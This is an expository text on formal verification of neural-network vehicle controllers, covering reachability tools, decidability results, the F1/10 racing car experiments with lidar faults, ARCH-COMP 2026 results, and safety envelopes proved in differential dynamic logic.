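
The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. It gave very different commands from different starting positions, so Ivanov and colleagues split the starting range into 13 pieces. Verisig proved that the car would earn the required reward from 12 of them, in no more than 112 steps. The proofs took 8 to 24 minutes each and about three hours in total. For the piece whose sets the paper plots, the bounds stayed tight until the car came back down the opposite hill and sped up. They then widened, but not enough to make the proof fail.

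The proof failed for the remaining piece, which contained the start at −0.6 from which the car fell short of that reward. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the network was trained on too few starts from that end of the range, and that engineers could retrain it with more.

In the second study, a four-rotor drone follows a planned route past obstacles. It is safe if it stays within 0.32 metres of the plan. Six variables describe its position and speed relative to the plan. Its network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses each action by planning ahead. The network picks one of eight actions, since pitch, roll and thrust each have two settings.

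A choice between separate actions makes the proof harder. If some states in the computed set lead to one action and some to another, the tool has to follow both branches. Even two possible actions at each of the 30 steps would give about a billion branches. Ivanov and colleagues took starting positions up to 5 centimetres from the plan in each of two horizontal directions and divided them into 16 squares. Verisig proved the 0.32-metre bound for all 16 squares in about seven and a half hours.

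The proof assumes that the drone starts at exactly the planned height, with no speed relative to the plan. It splits the ranges of the other two variables into four parts each, which gives 16 pieces. Allowing for errors in height and the three components of velocity, and splitting those ranges the same way, would give 4,096 pieces.

### Comparison with mixed-integer programming

Engineers can also bound a network's outputs with mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear conditions when some variables must be whole numbers. The sigmoid is not linear, so they enclose it between chains of straight segments. Each segment has a variable that is 1 if the neuron's input falls within it and 0 otherwise.

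Ivanov and colleagues wrote a program of this kind with about 100 segments for each neuron. They compared it with Verisig on networks of two to ten layers with 16 to 128 neurons per layer. The comparison covered only the networks, because mixed-integer programs can't represent most nonlinear plants. The mixed-integer program was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly because Verisig repeats the same computation for each layer.

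The mixed-integer program's running time was also less predictable from one network to the next. In one series, it took much less time on a nine-layer network than on an eight-layer one.

Ivanov and colleagues found a larger difference in 2021 with the network from the cruise control problem. Its inputs include the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, which both depend on the same underlying state. The mixed-integer program gives each input its own range and so loses the relationship between them. Its error was about ten times that of the newer Verisig. Most of its calculations took more than an hour, and the researchers stopped some after 24 hours. However, Verisig's developers wrote the mixed-integer program themselves, and a more specialised one might have done better.

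### Polynomials, star sets and regions

Other tools approximate the network with a polynomial instead of converting it exactly. *ReachNN* (2019) uses Bernstein polynomials, which it calculates from the network's outputs at a grid of points. It adds a bound on the difference between the polynomial and the network, and passes both to Flow*. The method does not depend on the activation function, so it works for ReLU networks as well as sigmoid ones. Its drawback is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten values per input, a network with two inputs needs 100 points and one with five needs 100,000. A network whose output changes sharply also needs a finer grid or a looser bound. Verisig avoids sampling by using a mathematically derived approximation of the sigmoid.

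Star sets describe the possible states geometrically instead of with a polynomial. A star set has a central point, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far a state can be from the centre along them. A layer's weights move the centre and change the directions. At a ReLU neuron, a tool can split the set in two, one part where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is not. This is exact, but in the worst case the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Alternatively, the tool can enclose both parts in a single larger set. The tool described in *NNV* (Johnson, 2020) offers both options for ReLU networks with linear plants. With a nonlinear plant, it can only over-approximate, and it uses another program, CORA, to compute the plant's motion.

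With exact analysis, NNV can determine whether a network violates a property and also construct the complete set of inputs for which it does, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). This set shows engineers how large the problem is. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends star sets to video inputs and to networks whose weights are slightly uncertain.

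In the cruise control problem, Ivanov and colleagues adjusted NNV and Verisig to have similar running times, although Verisig still took 50 to 100 per cent longer. By the end of the scenario, NNV's sets were two to three times as large as Verisig's, probably because NNV analyses the network and the plant in turn and loses some precision each time it passes a set from one to the other. The network used the hyperbolic tangent, for which star sets are only approximate, so the result does not show which tool is better for ReLU networks.

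A finite abstraction replaces a system's infinitely many states with a limited number of regions. Sun and colleagues used this method for a robot with a laser scanner. They divided the floor so that, from anywhere within one region, each laser beam hits the same edge of the same obstacle. Within each region, a linear formula then relates the scanner's readings to the robot's position. For each pair of regions, a solver checked whether the network could move the robot from the first to the second in one step.

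The solver has to consider which ReLU neurons are active. A network of 32 neurons has 4.3 billion combinations of active and inactive neurons, but in one region Sun and colleagues found that only 11 could occur. Ruling out impossible combinations in advance made the later checks 100 to 1,000 times faster.

The researchers keep every possible move from one region to another unless the solver can rule it out. They mark the regions that touch an obstacle as unsafe, then mark any region from which the robot could move to an unsafe one, and repeat the second step until no more regions are marked. A robot that starts in any remaining region will never hit an obstacle, however long it runs. Some starting points in the marked regions may also be safe, because the method includes moves that the robot might never make.

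The number of regions limits this approach. With 298 laser beams and 12 corners among the obstacles and walls, the method produced 142,487 regions, which makes about 20 billion pairs. Sun and colleagues group regions to reduce the number of checks. Their method also requires a robot with linear dynamics and a scanner that always faces the same way, so it would not apply directly to a car that turns.

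ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also divide the states into cells to analyse an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. In each cell, they replace the network with a linear formula and a margin for error. They can then analyse a controller that acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which avoids the growing number of control steps.

### What no algorithm can decide

Each of these tools sometimes fails to give an answer, and better programming can't completely prevent this. A type of yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

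Ivanov and colleagues show that input-output properties of a sigmoid network without a plant are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is an unproven claim in number theory that bears on exponentials, which appear in the sigmoid's formula. They don't need the conjecture for a network with one hidden layer if every input has a fixed range and certain exponentials are rational. Widening the ranges very slightly can satisfy the second condition. The proof replaces the exponentials with new variables, which leaves a statement about polynomials. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides all such statements.

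For deeper networks, the question has a weaker property called δ-decidability, which means an algorithm can always settle it if engineers relax every condition by a small amount δ. dReach provides this guarantee. It either proves that the real system cannot reach the unsafe set or reports that a system within δ of it could.

ReLU networks are easier in theory because input-output properties with linear conditions are decidable for them. The problem is still NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case.

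Reachability becomes undecidable when the network controls a plant and the loop runs without a time limit. Researchers already knew that it is undecidable for sufficiently complex plants, even with no controller. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that it is also undecidable for a trivial plant that just copies the network's output into the next state.

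The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that stores only a line number and two counters. Its program can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops.

Schilling and Zimmermann show how to build, for any program that uses two counters, a ReLU network that carries out one instruction at a time. The network has six hidden layers. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their new values. Each turn of the control loop feeds the new values back into the network, so the loop runs the program. They define the target states as those in which the program has reached its last line. The loop reaches one of these states exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that decided reachability for every closed loop would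 also decide which programs stop, which no algorithm can do.

No real vehicle is designed to work like this. The theorem means that no tool can always be right and always finish with a definite answer, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular vehicle. Over-approximating tools don't always reach a definite answer, so they may fail to prove that a safe vehicle is safe, but their proofs are sound.

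Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is semi-decidable for some plants, including simple models of adaptive cruise control. An algorithm will eventually find out if the system can reach an unsafe state, but it may run forever if the system can't. Engineers still waiting for a result therefore don't know whether the system is safe.

The undecidability proof depends on a loop that can run for an unlimited number of steps. With a ReLU network and a piecewise linear plant, the states reachable in a fixed number of steps form a finite number of flat-sided shapes, which an algorithm can compute exactly. Engineers can still prove that particular systems are safe for all time, for example by finding an invariant, but no algorithm can do so for every safe system.

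## How far the proofs reach: a racing car, and what tools can handle now

Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, who built Verisig, later applied it to the F1/10, a racing car one-tenth of full size. They trained neural networks to steer the car round a corner in a corridor, tried to prove that it would stay clear of the walls, and then ran the same networks on the physical car.

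### A corridor, a corner and a laser scanner

The networks' only input comes from a lidar scanner, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to the first thing each ray hits. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, and covers everything except a 90-degree wedge behind the car. The researchers capped the range at 5 metres because their scanner was unreliable beyond that. Ten times a second, the network receives the distances and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. The throttle stays constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. (The car can reach 40 mph.)

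Verisig needs equations for both the car and the scanner. The car's equations have four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. They ignore sideways slip, which is small at low speeds. For the scanner, the researchers wrote an observation model, a formula that gives each ray's reading from the car's position and heading. If a straight wall is d metres away at its nearest point, and the ray points at an angle α from the direct line to that point, the reading is:

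d / cos α

Slight uncertainty about the car's heading makes some of the network's inputs very uncertain. Suppose the wall is 0.75 metres away and the car turns by one degree. The reading from a ray that was pointing straight at the wall changes by about a tenth of a millimetre, but the reading from a ray at 80 degrees, almost parallel to the wall, can jump from 4.32 metres to 4.79.

Near the corner, a ray may hit any of four walls, and each wall has its own formula. If the ray hits one wall from some of the car's possible positions and a different wall from others, Verisig has to follow both cases. The difficulty of the proof grows exponentially with the number of rays.

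The car must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, wherever it starts within a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the corridor. In that time, the controller issues 70 steering commands, and the car can reach top speed, take a right-angle turn and get about halfway along the next corridor.

### Ten proofs out of twelve

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries commands in simulation and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The network earned a reward for each step without a crash. The researchers penalized sharp steering outside the turns because smooth controllers are easier to verify. They used two algorithms, DDPG and TD3, a variant of DDPG designed to make training more stable. With each algorithm, they trained six networks, three with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and three with two hidden layers of 128. All twelve networks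 used only 21 rays.

Verisig analysed the starting range in pieces half a centimetre wide. When a proof failed, the researchers cut the pieces to 0.2 centimetres and then to 0.1. If Verisig had not finished after 10 hours at the smallest size, they stopped it. Verisig proved the requirement for ten of the twelve networks. The average time per piece ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 hours across the networks, so a complete proof needed roughly 2 to 19 days of processor time, though the researchers' 80-core machine could work on many pieces at once.

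With 41 rays, Verisig proved 98 of 100 pieces for a network with layers of 64 neurons, and the researchers stopped work on the other two after 24 hours. Verisig failed with 41 rays and layers of 128 neurons, and with 61 rays at either layer size. The practical limit was therefore about 40 rays, less than 4 per cent of a full scan.

Ivanov and colleagues estimate that analysing the network took roughly 10 per cent of the verification time. In individual results, the share ranged from about 5 per cent for the 41-ray network to 20 per cent for one of the larger 21-ray networks. Analysing the car and the scanner took the rest. Even if analysing the network took no time, these proofs would take at most a fifth less time.

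### The same networks in a real corridor

The researchers then drove the car in a real corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Some of its surfaces were reflective, so they tested each of the 21-ray networks ten times with most of those surfaces covered and ten times with none covered. Each run lasted seven seconds. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier than keeping the 0.3 metres of clearance required in the proof.

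| Controller | Piece size in the proof | Safe runs out of 10, surfaces covered | Safe runs out of 10, unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64×64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 64×64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64×64, no. 3 | Not proved | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 3 | Not proved | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 64×64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
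| TD3 64×64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64×64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128×128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128×128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 128×128, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs (91 per cent) were safe. In the unmodified corridor, 72 (60 per cent) were safe. The first DDPG controller with layers of 64 crashed every time there, although Verisig had proved it safe. The third, which Verisig had failed to prove safe, was safe in 8 runs out of 10. Ten runs is a small sample, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

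A failed proof doesn't mean a controller is dangerous. But if the equations had been exact, no controller with a proof could have hit a wall from a permitted start. Even with the surfaces covered, controllers with proofs crashed in 10 of 100 runs, which Ivanov and colleagues blame on scanner faults they could not completely eliminate.

They also conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance in the covered corridor. If that means proved controllers did better than unproved ones, their results don't support it. The two controllers without a proof were safe in 19 of their 20 covered runs, slightly better than the others, which were safe in 90 of 100. The covered runs are better evidence that the equations describe the car and scanner fairly well when nothing reflects the rays.

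The piece size may be more informative than the proof itself. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for smaller pieces as a sign that the network is more sensitive to changes in its input. In the unmodified corridor, controllers proved safe with half-centimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, while those that needed smaller pieces were safe in 12 of 30. However, six of the seven controllers in the first group were trained with TD3 and all three in the second with DDPG, so the training method could explain the difference.

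### Walls that the scanner missed

A laser ray that hits a reflective surface can bounce away, so the scanner detects no obstacle in that direction. A network that receives several such readings near a corner may steer towards a wall as if it were a gap.

To check the observation model, Ivanov and colleagues parked the car in known positions and compared real scans with the formula's predictions. More than 90 per cent of the unreflected rays were within 5 centimetres of the predicted distance. But the formula had no term for rays lost to reflection, which could give a reading of 5 metres for a wall 1 metre away.

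The researchers tested this explanation by removing five rays at random around the turn in simulation. They report results for four controllers, all of which Verisig had proved safe under the original formula. The first DDPG controller with layers of 64 was safe in 24 per cent of these simulated runs, and had been safe in 0 of 10 runs in the real corridor. The second DDPG controller with layers of 128 was safe in 51 per cent of simulated runs and 4 of 10 real ones. The first TD3 controller with layers of 64 was safe in 75 per cent of simulated runs and the first with layers of 128 in 83 per cent, and each had been safe in 9 of 10 real runs. The similar pattern suggests that missing rays caused most of the crashes.

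Engineers call this mismatch between a model and the physical system the simulation-to-reality gap. Verisig proved that the car stays clear of the walls if its motion and its scanner readings match the equations. In the unmodified corridor the scanner readings did not match, so the proof did not apply.

This is a strong objection to relying on the proof in that corridor, but not to trajectory safety as a standard. The researchers could tell that the controller had failed because they saw the car hit a wall, which is a fact about its trajectory. Checking its steering commands one at a time would not have revealed the problem either, if the test scans had come from the same formula. Real scans would have had rays missing, which is an advantage of testing on recordings. But the evaluator would still need to know where the car was to decide which steering angle was right for an incomplete scan.

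The obvious fix is to keep the requirement and add missing rays to the observation model. The proof would then be much harder, because there are 20,349 ways to choose five rays out of 21, and the missing ones can change from scan to scan. No tool could complete such a proof for the controllers that crashed in the simulation with missing rays, because the requirement would be false for them. The researchers tried to train a network to cope with these faults, but neither algorithm produced one.

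### Proving a track one segment at a time

The original proof also covered only 7 seconds of driving on one corner. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, removed that limit by dividing the track into five kinds of segment: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of states that include the car's position, heading and speed.

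They had to establish two things:

1. From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
2. Every state in an exit region is also in the entry region of any segment that could come next.

If both hold, a car that enters the first segment safely will enter the second safely, and so on for any number of segments in any order. The researchers don't need to know the track in advance or analyse a whole lap.

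This only works if the car leaves each segment in nearly the same state as it entered. An algorithm chose the regions from simulated runs. The entry region it found was 8 centimetres wide, in a 1.5-metre corridor. The car's heading had to be within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, and its speed had to be exactly 2.4 metres per second. The researchers enlarged the regions slightly for the proofs to allow for over-approximation. They also changed the training rewards and repeated the procedure three or four times before a proof succeeded.

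The car has separate steering networks for the 90-degree and 120-degree turns, and other networks classify the current segment from the scan. The classification can be wrong, because a sharp turn beyond the scanner's range looks like a straight segment. The proof therefore covers the networks together, including periods when the car uses the wrong steering network.

The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so the car can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before it responds. Allowing for this delay raised the number of pieces for each turn from 20 to 1,000, and the proofs needed much more computation as a result. The average piece took between 6 and 12 hours, depending on the turn, and some took more than 60. Together, the four turns needed over four years of processor time, or about 19 days on an 80-core machine running at full capacity.

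Verifying straights took far less computation, under a day of processor time, although the proof covers a straight of any length above a minimum. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car keeps returning to a narrow region and stays within safe limits in between. The region is not an invariant, because the car may drift out of it and then steer back.

The result covers unlimited driving on an unlimited number of tracks, a big advance over a proof for one corner. But the researchers proved it only for a simulated car with 21 lidar rays, and the lidar model again had no missing rays. The longer horizon doesn't fix the mismatch between modeled and real lidar that caused the crashes in the real corridor.

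### What the tools solved in 2026

Developers of verification tools compare their progress in an annual friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, which has a category for neural-network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round. Four tools worked on 12 problems, all on the same hardware. Some of the results were:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
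|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved | No result |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Four-rotor drone reaching a set height | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved | No result |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 227 s, smaller starting set | Not proved | No result | No result |
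| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | No result | Not proved | No result |

In the cruise control problem, the controlled car must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel behind the car ahead, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. On a very similar problem, the 2021 version of Verisig took about 25 minutes for each piece of the starting set. The comparison is rough because the computers and starting sets may differ, but problems of this size have clearly become easy.

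The way a network is trained can matter as much as the tool that verifies it. The two robot controllers have networks of the same size and face the same task, but the developers trained one on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified that one about 180 times faster than the other.

The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds and has to hold the pole steady from the eighth second to the tenth, so a tool must follow it through 500 steps. CORA succeeded only when each of the four starting variables was limited to 40 per cent of its range, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original set of starting states. The docking problem has fairly simple physics and a controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. However, the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft, and no tool has solved the problem.

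At least one tool settled each of the other ten problems, one of them in simplified form, either by proving that the requirement held or by finding a trajectory that broke it. Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 problems as in 2025 and reported essentially the same outcomes. The most notable change was in speed. For example, JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14.

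Modelling choices can also reverse a result. Three of the tools proved that a controller for a single pendulum meets its requirement when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax can only analyse a controller that acts continuously, and under that assumption it found a trajectory that violates the requirement.

### Aircraft that climb or descend

The simplified problem concerns VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. The early ACAS Xu networks, which Bak and Tran found unsafe, give pilots advice on turning, while VerticalCAS gives advice on when to climb or descend. It has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and its previous advice determines which one it uses next.

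The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. For the next ten seconds, the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height. The full requirement covers every response the pilot might choose, but the tools analysed only fixed responses. For a pilot who always accelerates at the middle of the permitted range, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the system safe at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. For a pilot who always makes the worst permitted choice, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe only at the slowest descent rate. The tools produced every result in less than half a second.

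The violation at 28.5 feet per second is weak evidence about the networks, because no advice could have prevented it. The aircraft starts at most 33 feet above the 100-foot limit, and it descends more than 35 feet in two seconds even if the pilot immediately pulls up at the strongest acceleration in the model (a third of gravity). A violation is also not the same as a collision, since the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the test ends.

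### From lidar to cameras

A proof for a camera-based controller needs a formula for every pixel. One way to get these formulas is to build a synthetic 3D scene, where the position, shape and colour of every surface are known exactly, so a rendering program can calculate the image from any camera position. The verification tool has to bound each pixel's value over a whole set of positions. If the edge of an object could fall on either side of a pixel, the bound has to include both colours. The same difficulty arises when a lidar ray might hit either of two walls, but a camera gives the controller far more inputs.

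ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues analysed a taxiing aircraft that also steers by camera, but along a single runway. A proof in a synthetic scene applies only to the light and surfaces that the scene's designers included. If they leave out glare on a wet road, the proof has the same weakness as the one for the racing car. An alternative is to measure perception error with real cameras and bound it statistically.

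### The distance to a production car

None of these tools is close to verifying an entire production driving system. The networks in the 2026 competition have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. A single colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, and a robotaxi such as Waymo's also processes lidar and radar data.

The problems also leave out realistic traffic. The racing car drives alone between bare walls, and the car ahead in the cruise control problem brakes in a fixed way. The competition's controllers receive the state of the system they control directly, so its problems don't test for the sensor faults that caused the crashes in the corridor. Faster tools would help with larger problems, but someone would still have to write equations for sensor readings in rain or beside a glass building.

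Sasaki and colleagues say that tools can handle larger networks when they analyse the network without the plant it controls. Engineers could therefore verify larger networks if they could turn a requirement on the vehicle's trajectory into a condition on the network's outputs.

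## Turning trajectory safety back into a test of each decision

Engineers can verify a network without its plant and still learn about the vehicle's safety only if they first work out which outputs are safe in each state. A network that always chooses a safe output then can't cause a crash. Like accuracy, this test is applied to one decision at a time, but the two can give different results for the same output.

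### Staying where the brakes still work

If an invariant (a set of states that the closed loop never leaves) contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, every trajectory is safe.

The toy car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance at speed v is v²/16. The obvious candidate is the set S of states from which the car can still stop, which are those where the gap d is greater than v²/16.

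Engineers can prove that trajectories stay in such a set by finding a barrier certificate. This is a function of the state that is negative at every permitted start and zero or more in every unsafe state, and that never rises from negative to zero along a trajectory. A candidate for the toy car is the stopping distance minus the gap:

B = v²/16 − d.

While the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at v metres per second, so B stays constant. While the car cruises, only the gap shrinks, so B rises, by 2 metres every tenth of a second at 20 metres per second. B is therefore a barrier certificate only if the controller stops cruising in time.

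A safety envelope defines what "in time" means. For each state in S, it is the set of actions that keep the vehicle in S until the next decision. If the controller always picks an action from the envelope, every trajectory is safe, and the proof is short:

1. The vehicle starts in S.
2. If the vehicle is in S at one decision, the chosen action keeps it there up to and including the next decision.
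3. It is therefore in S at the second decision, and so at the third, and at every later one.
4. S contains no unsafe states, so the vehicle never reaches one.

This argument holds for a drive of any length, unlike a proof that follows the reachable set for a fixed number of steps. The envelope must contain at least one action for every state in S, or the controller could reach a state with no safe action. The toy car always has one, because braking keeps B constant.

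### The 27-metre rule

Suppose the toy car is travelling at 20 metres per second and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If it doesn't brake now, it will be 2 metres closer at the next decision, and it will then need more than 25 metres to stop short of the obstacle. The controller may therefore leave the brakes off only if

d − 2 > 25,

which means a gap of more than 27 metres. At other speeds the rule is d − 0.1v > v²/16, so at 10 metres per second the limit is 7.25 metres.

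If the detector misses the obstacle at 40 metres, the car will be at 38 metres when the next frame arrives and can still stop, so the decision passes. If the detector misses it at 26 metres, the car will be at 24 metres when the next frame arrives, and full braking will no longer be enough, so the decision fails. An accuracy score counts both misses equally, as false negatives.

In the earlier example, a detector that missed 17 frames let the car stop, and one that missed 18 caused a crash. The envelope test passes the first 17 misses in both runs and fails the 18th, at 26 metres. Because the car travels 2 metres between frames, it receives exactly one frame between 27 and 25 metres, wherever the approach began. If the car is still cruising at that point, it will crash if the detector misses that frame and stop in time if it doesn't.

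### From a proof about cars to a condition on a network

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turned this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. It combines an automatic check of the network with a proof about the vehicle that people construct using proof-checking software.

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about hybrid systems. Its programs can assign values, test conditions, choose between alternatives and let variables change according to differential equations. If α is a program, [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α. A typical safety claim is:

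start → [(control; plant)\*] safe.

The star means the program can repeat the control and plant steps any number of times, so this claim has no time limit either. The control step leaves the choice of action open. In a cruise control example, it allows full braking at any time and other accelerations only when certain conditions hold. A proof therefore covers every controller that chooses only allowed actions. An interactive tool called KeYmaera X checks the proof, which relies on an invariant.

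VerSAILLE then works in three steps:

1. A tool called ModelPlex converts the control step into a formula that takes a state and a proposed action, and is true only if the envelope allows that action.
2. A network verifier looks for an input that lies in the invariant but for which the network's output makes the formula false.
3. If the verifier proves that there is no such input, the safety proof also holds with the network as the controller.

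To justify the last step, Teuber and colleagues write the network itself as a program in the logic. The original control step could have chosen any action that this program takes, so replacing the control step with the program adds no new behaviour.

The second step needed a new verifier because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, and standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers' tool, NCubeV, encloses each curve between straight segments, divides the inputs into regions and runs a standard verifier on each. It then tests every apparent violation against the exact formula. This test is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within a small enough region, so the test involves only the network's few inputs rather than its hundreds of neurons.

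An algorithm can always answer this question for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, because people have already found the invariant, which is the undecidable part.

### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

In the cruise control study, a network sets the acceleration of a car following another car that travels at constant speed. In the first version of their paper, Teuber and colleagues report that a network with four layers of 64 neurons produced unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and that these led to crashes. They trained it further, starting about 13 per cent of the runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds of this training, NCubeV proved the network safe except when the gap was below 0.08, on a scale that went up to 100. The researchers suggest a separate emergency brake for those states.

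They also tried four bounded-time tools on the larger network. Only NNV proved anything, taking nearly 12 minutes to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009 per cent of the states that NCubeV had covered. NCubeV took 70 seconds to prove safety from all of those states over unlimited time. The comparison somewhat favours NCubeV, because the 70 seconds exclude the human work on the envelope and the other tools date from 2022.

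A larger study used VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots when to climb or descend, in a version whose networks have six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The researchers took the envelope from an earlier published proof. They assumed an intruder in level flight and checked eight cases, one for each piece of advice the system might have given last. They left out "clear of conflict" advice, as in the earlier proof.

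Teuber and colleagues proved two of the eight cases safe, those where the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. In the other six, NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of inputs with unsafe advice. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then advises a descent at that rate. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later, although better advice would have avoided it. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two cases previously proved safe had violations.

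The third study involved an airship steering through gusts of wind. Its network did very well on average, but NCubeV showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, which ordinary testing had not revealed. Unlikely gusts could make it fail there.

The largest networks in these studies have 270 ReLU neurons. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that stay safe indefinitely.

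Other researchers train a second network to act as the barrier certificate, which avoids the need for an existing proof, but they still have to verify the certificate. According to Teuber and colleagues, nobody has done this for plants that move continuously when the controller is more complex than a single linear layer.

### A highway proof meets a simulator

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied VerSAILLE to a car on a straight, single-lane highway, a challenge set for that year's ABZ conference on formal methods. In their model, the car ahead may brake or accelerate at any moment, and the controlled car's braking strength can vary but never falls below a guaranteed minimum. The controlled car may hold its speed only if the gap exceeds the RSS following distance, calculated with the longest time between decisions as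 the response time and no allowance for acceleration. With the toy car's numbers, that distance is 27 metres for a stationary obstacle. They proved in KeYmaera X that a car that obeys this rule, along with similar rules for braking and accelerating, never hits the car ahead, provided it could still stop in time at the start.

The researchers then found that "brake" meant something different in highway-env, the simulator that came with the challenge. The brake command slows the car in the written specification, but the simulator's configuration made it lower a target speed by 5 metres per second. If a car was doing 10 with a target of 20, braking would lower the target to 15 and the car would still speed up. The proof did not apply to such a car, so the researchers changed the setting and trained a new network with two layers of 256 neurons.

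According to Prebet and colleagues, the new network drove 1,000 simulated trips without a crash. NCubeV then took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network broke the rules. Starting the simulator from sample states in those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented every one. When the front car made an emergency stop, the same procedure produced 3,593 crashes.

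The test of single decisions exposed crashes that the test of whole trajectories had missed, because the 1,000 trips covered too narrow a range of situations. The simulator's other cars follow IDM, the car-following formula, and rarely brake hard. The simulator also gave the car full braking power on every trip, and it seems to start trips from only a small part of the permitted states.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network in traffic where cars often made emergency stops. This network had no crashes in 1,000 trips behind a braking car, but NCubeV still found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations started in these regions again produced thousands of crashes. The study therefore proved that the envelope was safe, but not that either network was.

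In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car would have hit the one in front even if it had braked at once, which the proof had ruled out. These crashes happened because the simulator calculates motion in short steps. With shorter steps they disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

The toy car shows how this can happen. Suppose a simulator moves the car for a tenth of a second at its old speed, then lowers the speed by 0.8 metres per second, and repeats. From 20 metres per second, the simulated car takes 26 metres to stop, while the real one takes 25. A car that starts braking with 25.5 metres left therefore crashes in the simulator but would stop in time on the road. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the simulated stopping distance falls to 25.1 metres.

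Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong throughout, and the written specification supported this choice. They acknowledge that the model will sometimes be wrong instead. A real car could also behave differently from both the model and the simulator.

### Checking each output on the road

Engineers can also apply the envelope while the vehicle is driving. A small program checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any action the envelope doesn't allow with one it does. The network can be any size because the program examines only its output.

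*Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, presents such a check for an autonomous off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, designed in a project with the US Army. A planner gives the vehicle a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed limit. The network has to steer the vehicle to each one within a margin of error. A state is "safe" if the vehicle can still reach the waypoint from it, so the check guarantees that the vehicle follows the route. The planner is responsible for avoiding obstacles.

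Kopylov and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state, and that every safe state has a safe action unless the vehicle has already arrived. A run-time check depends on the second theorem, because otherwise it could reject the network's action with no safe action to replace it. The check consists of a few inequalities, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly.

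The proof took several months, even though the model treats the vehicle as a point on flat ground that can change its steering instantly. The first definition of a safe state ruled out many of the planner's waypoints, so the researchers relaxed it and proved the theorems again.

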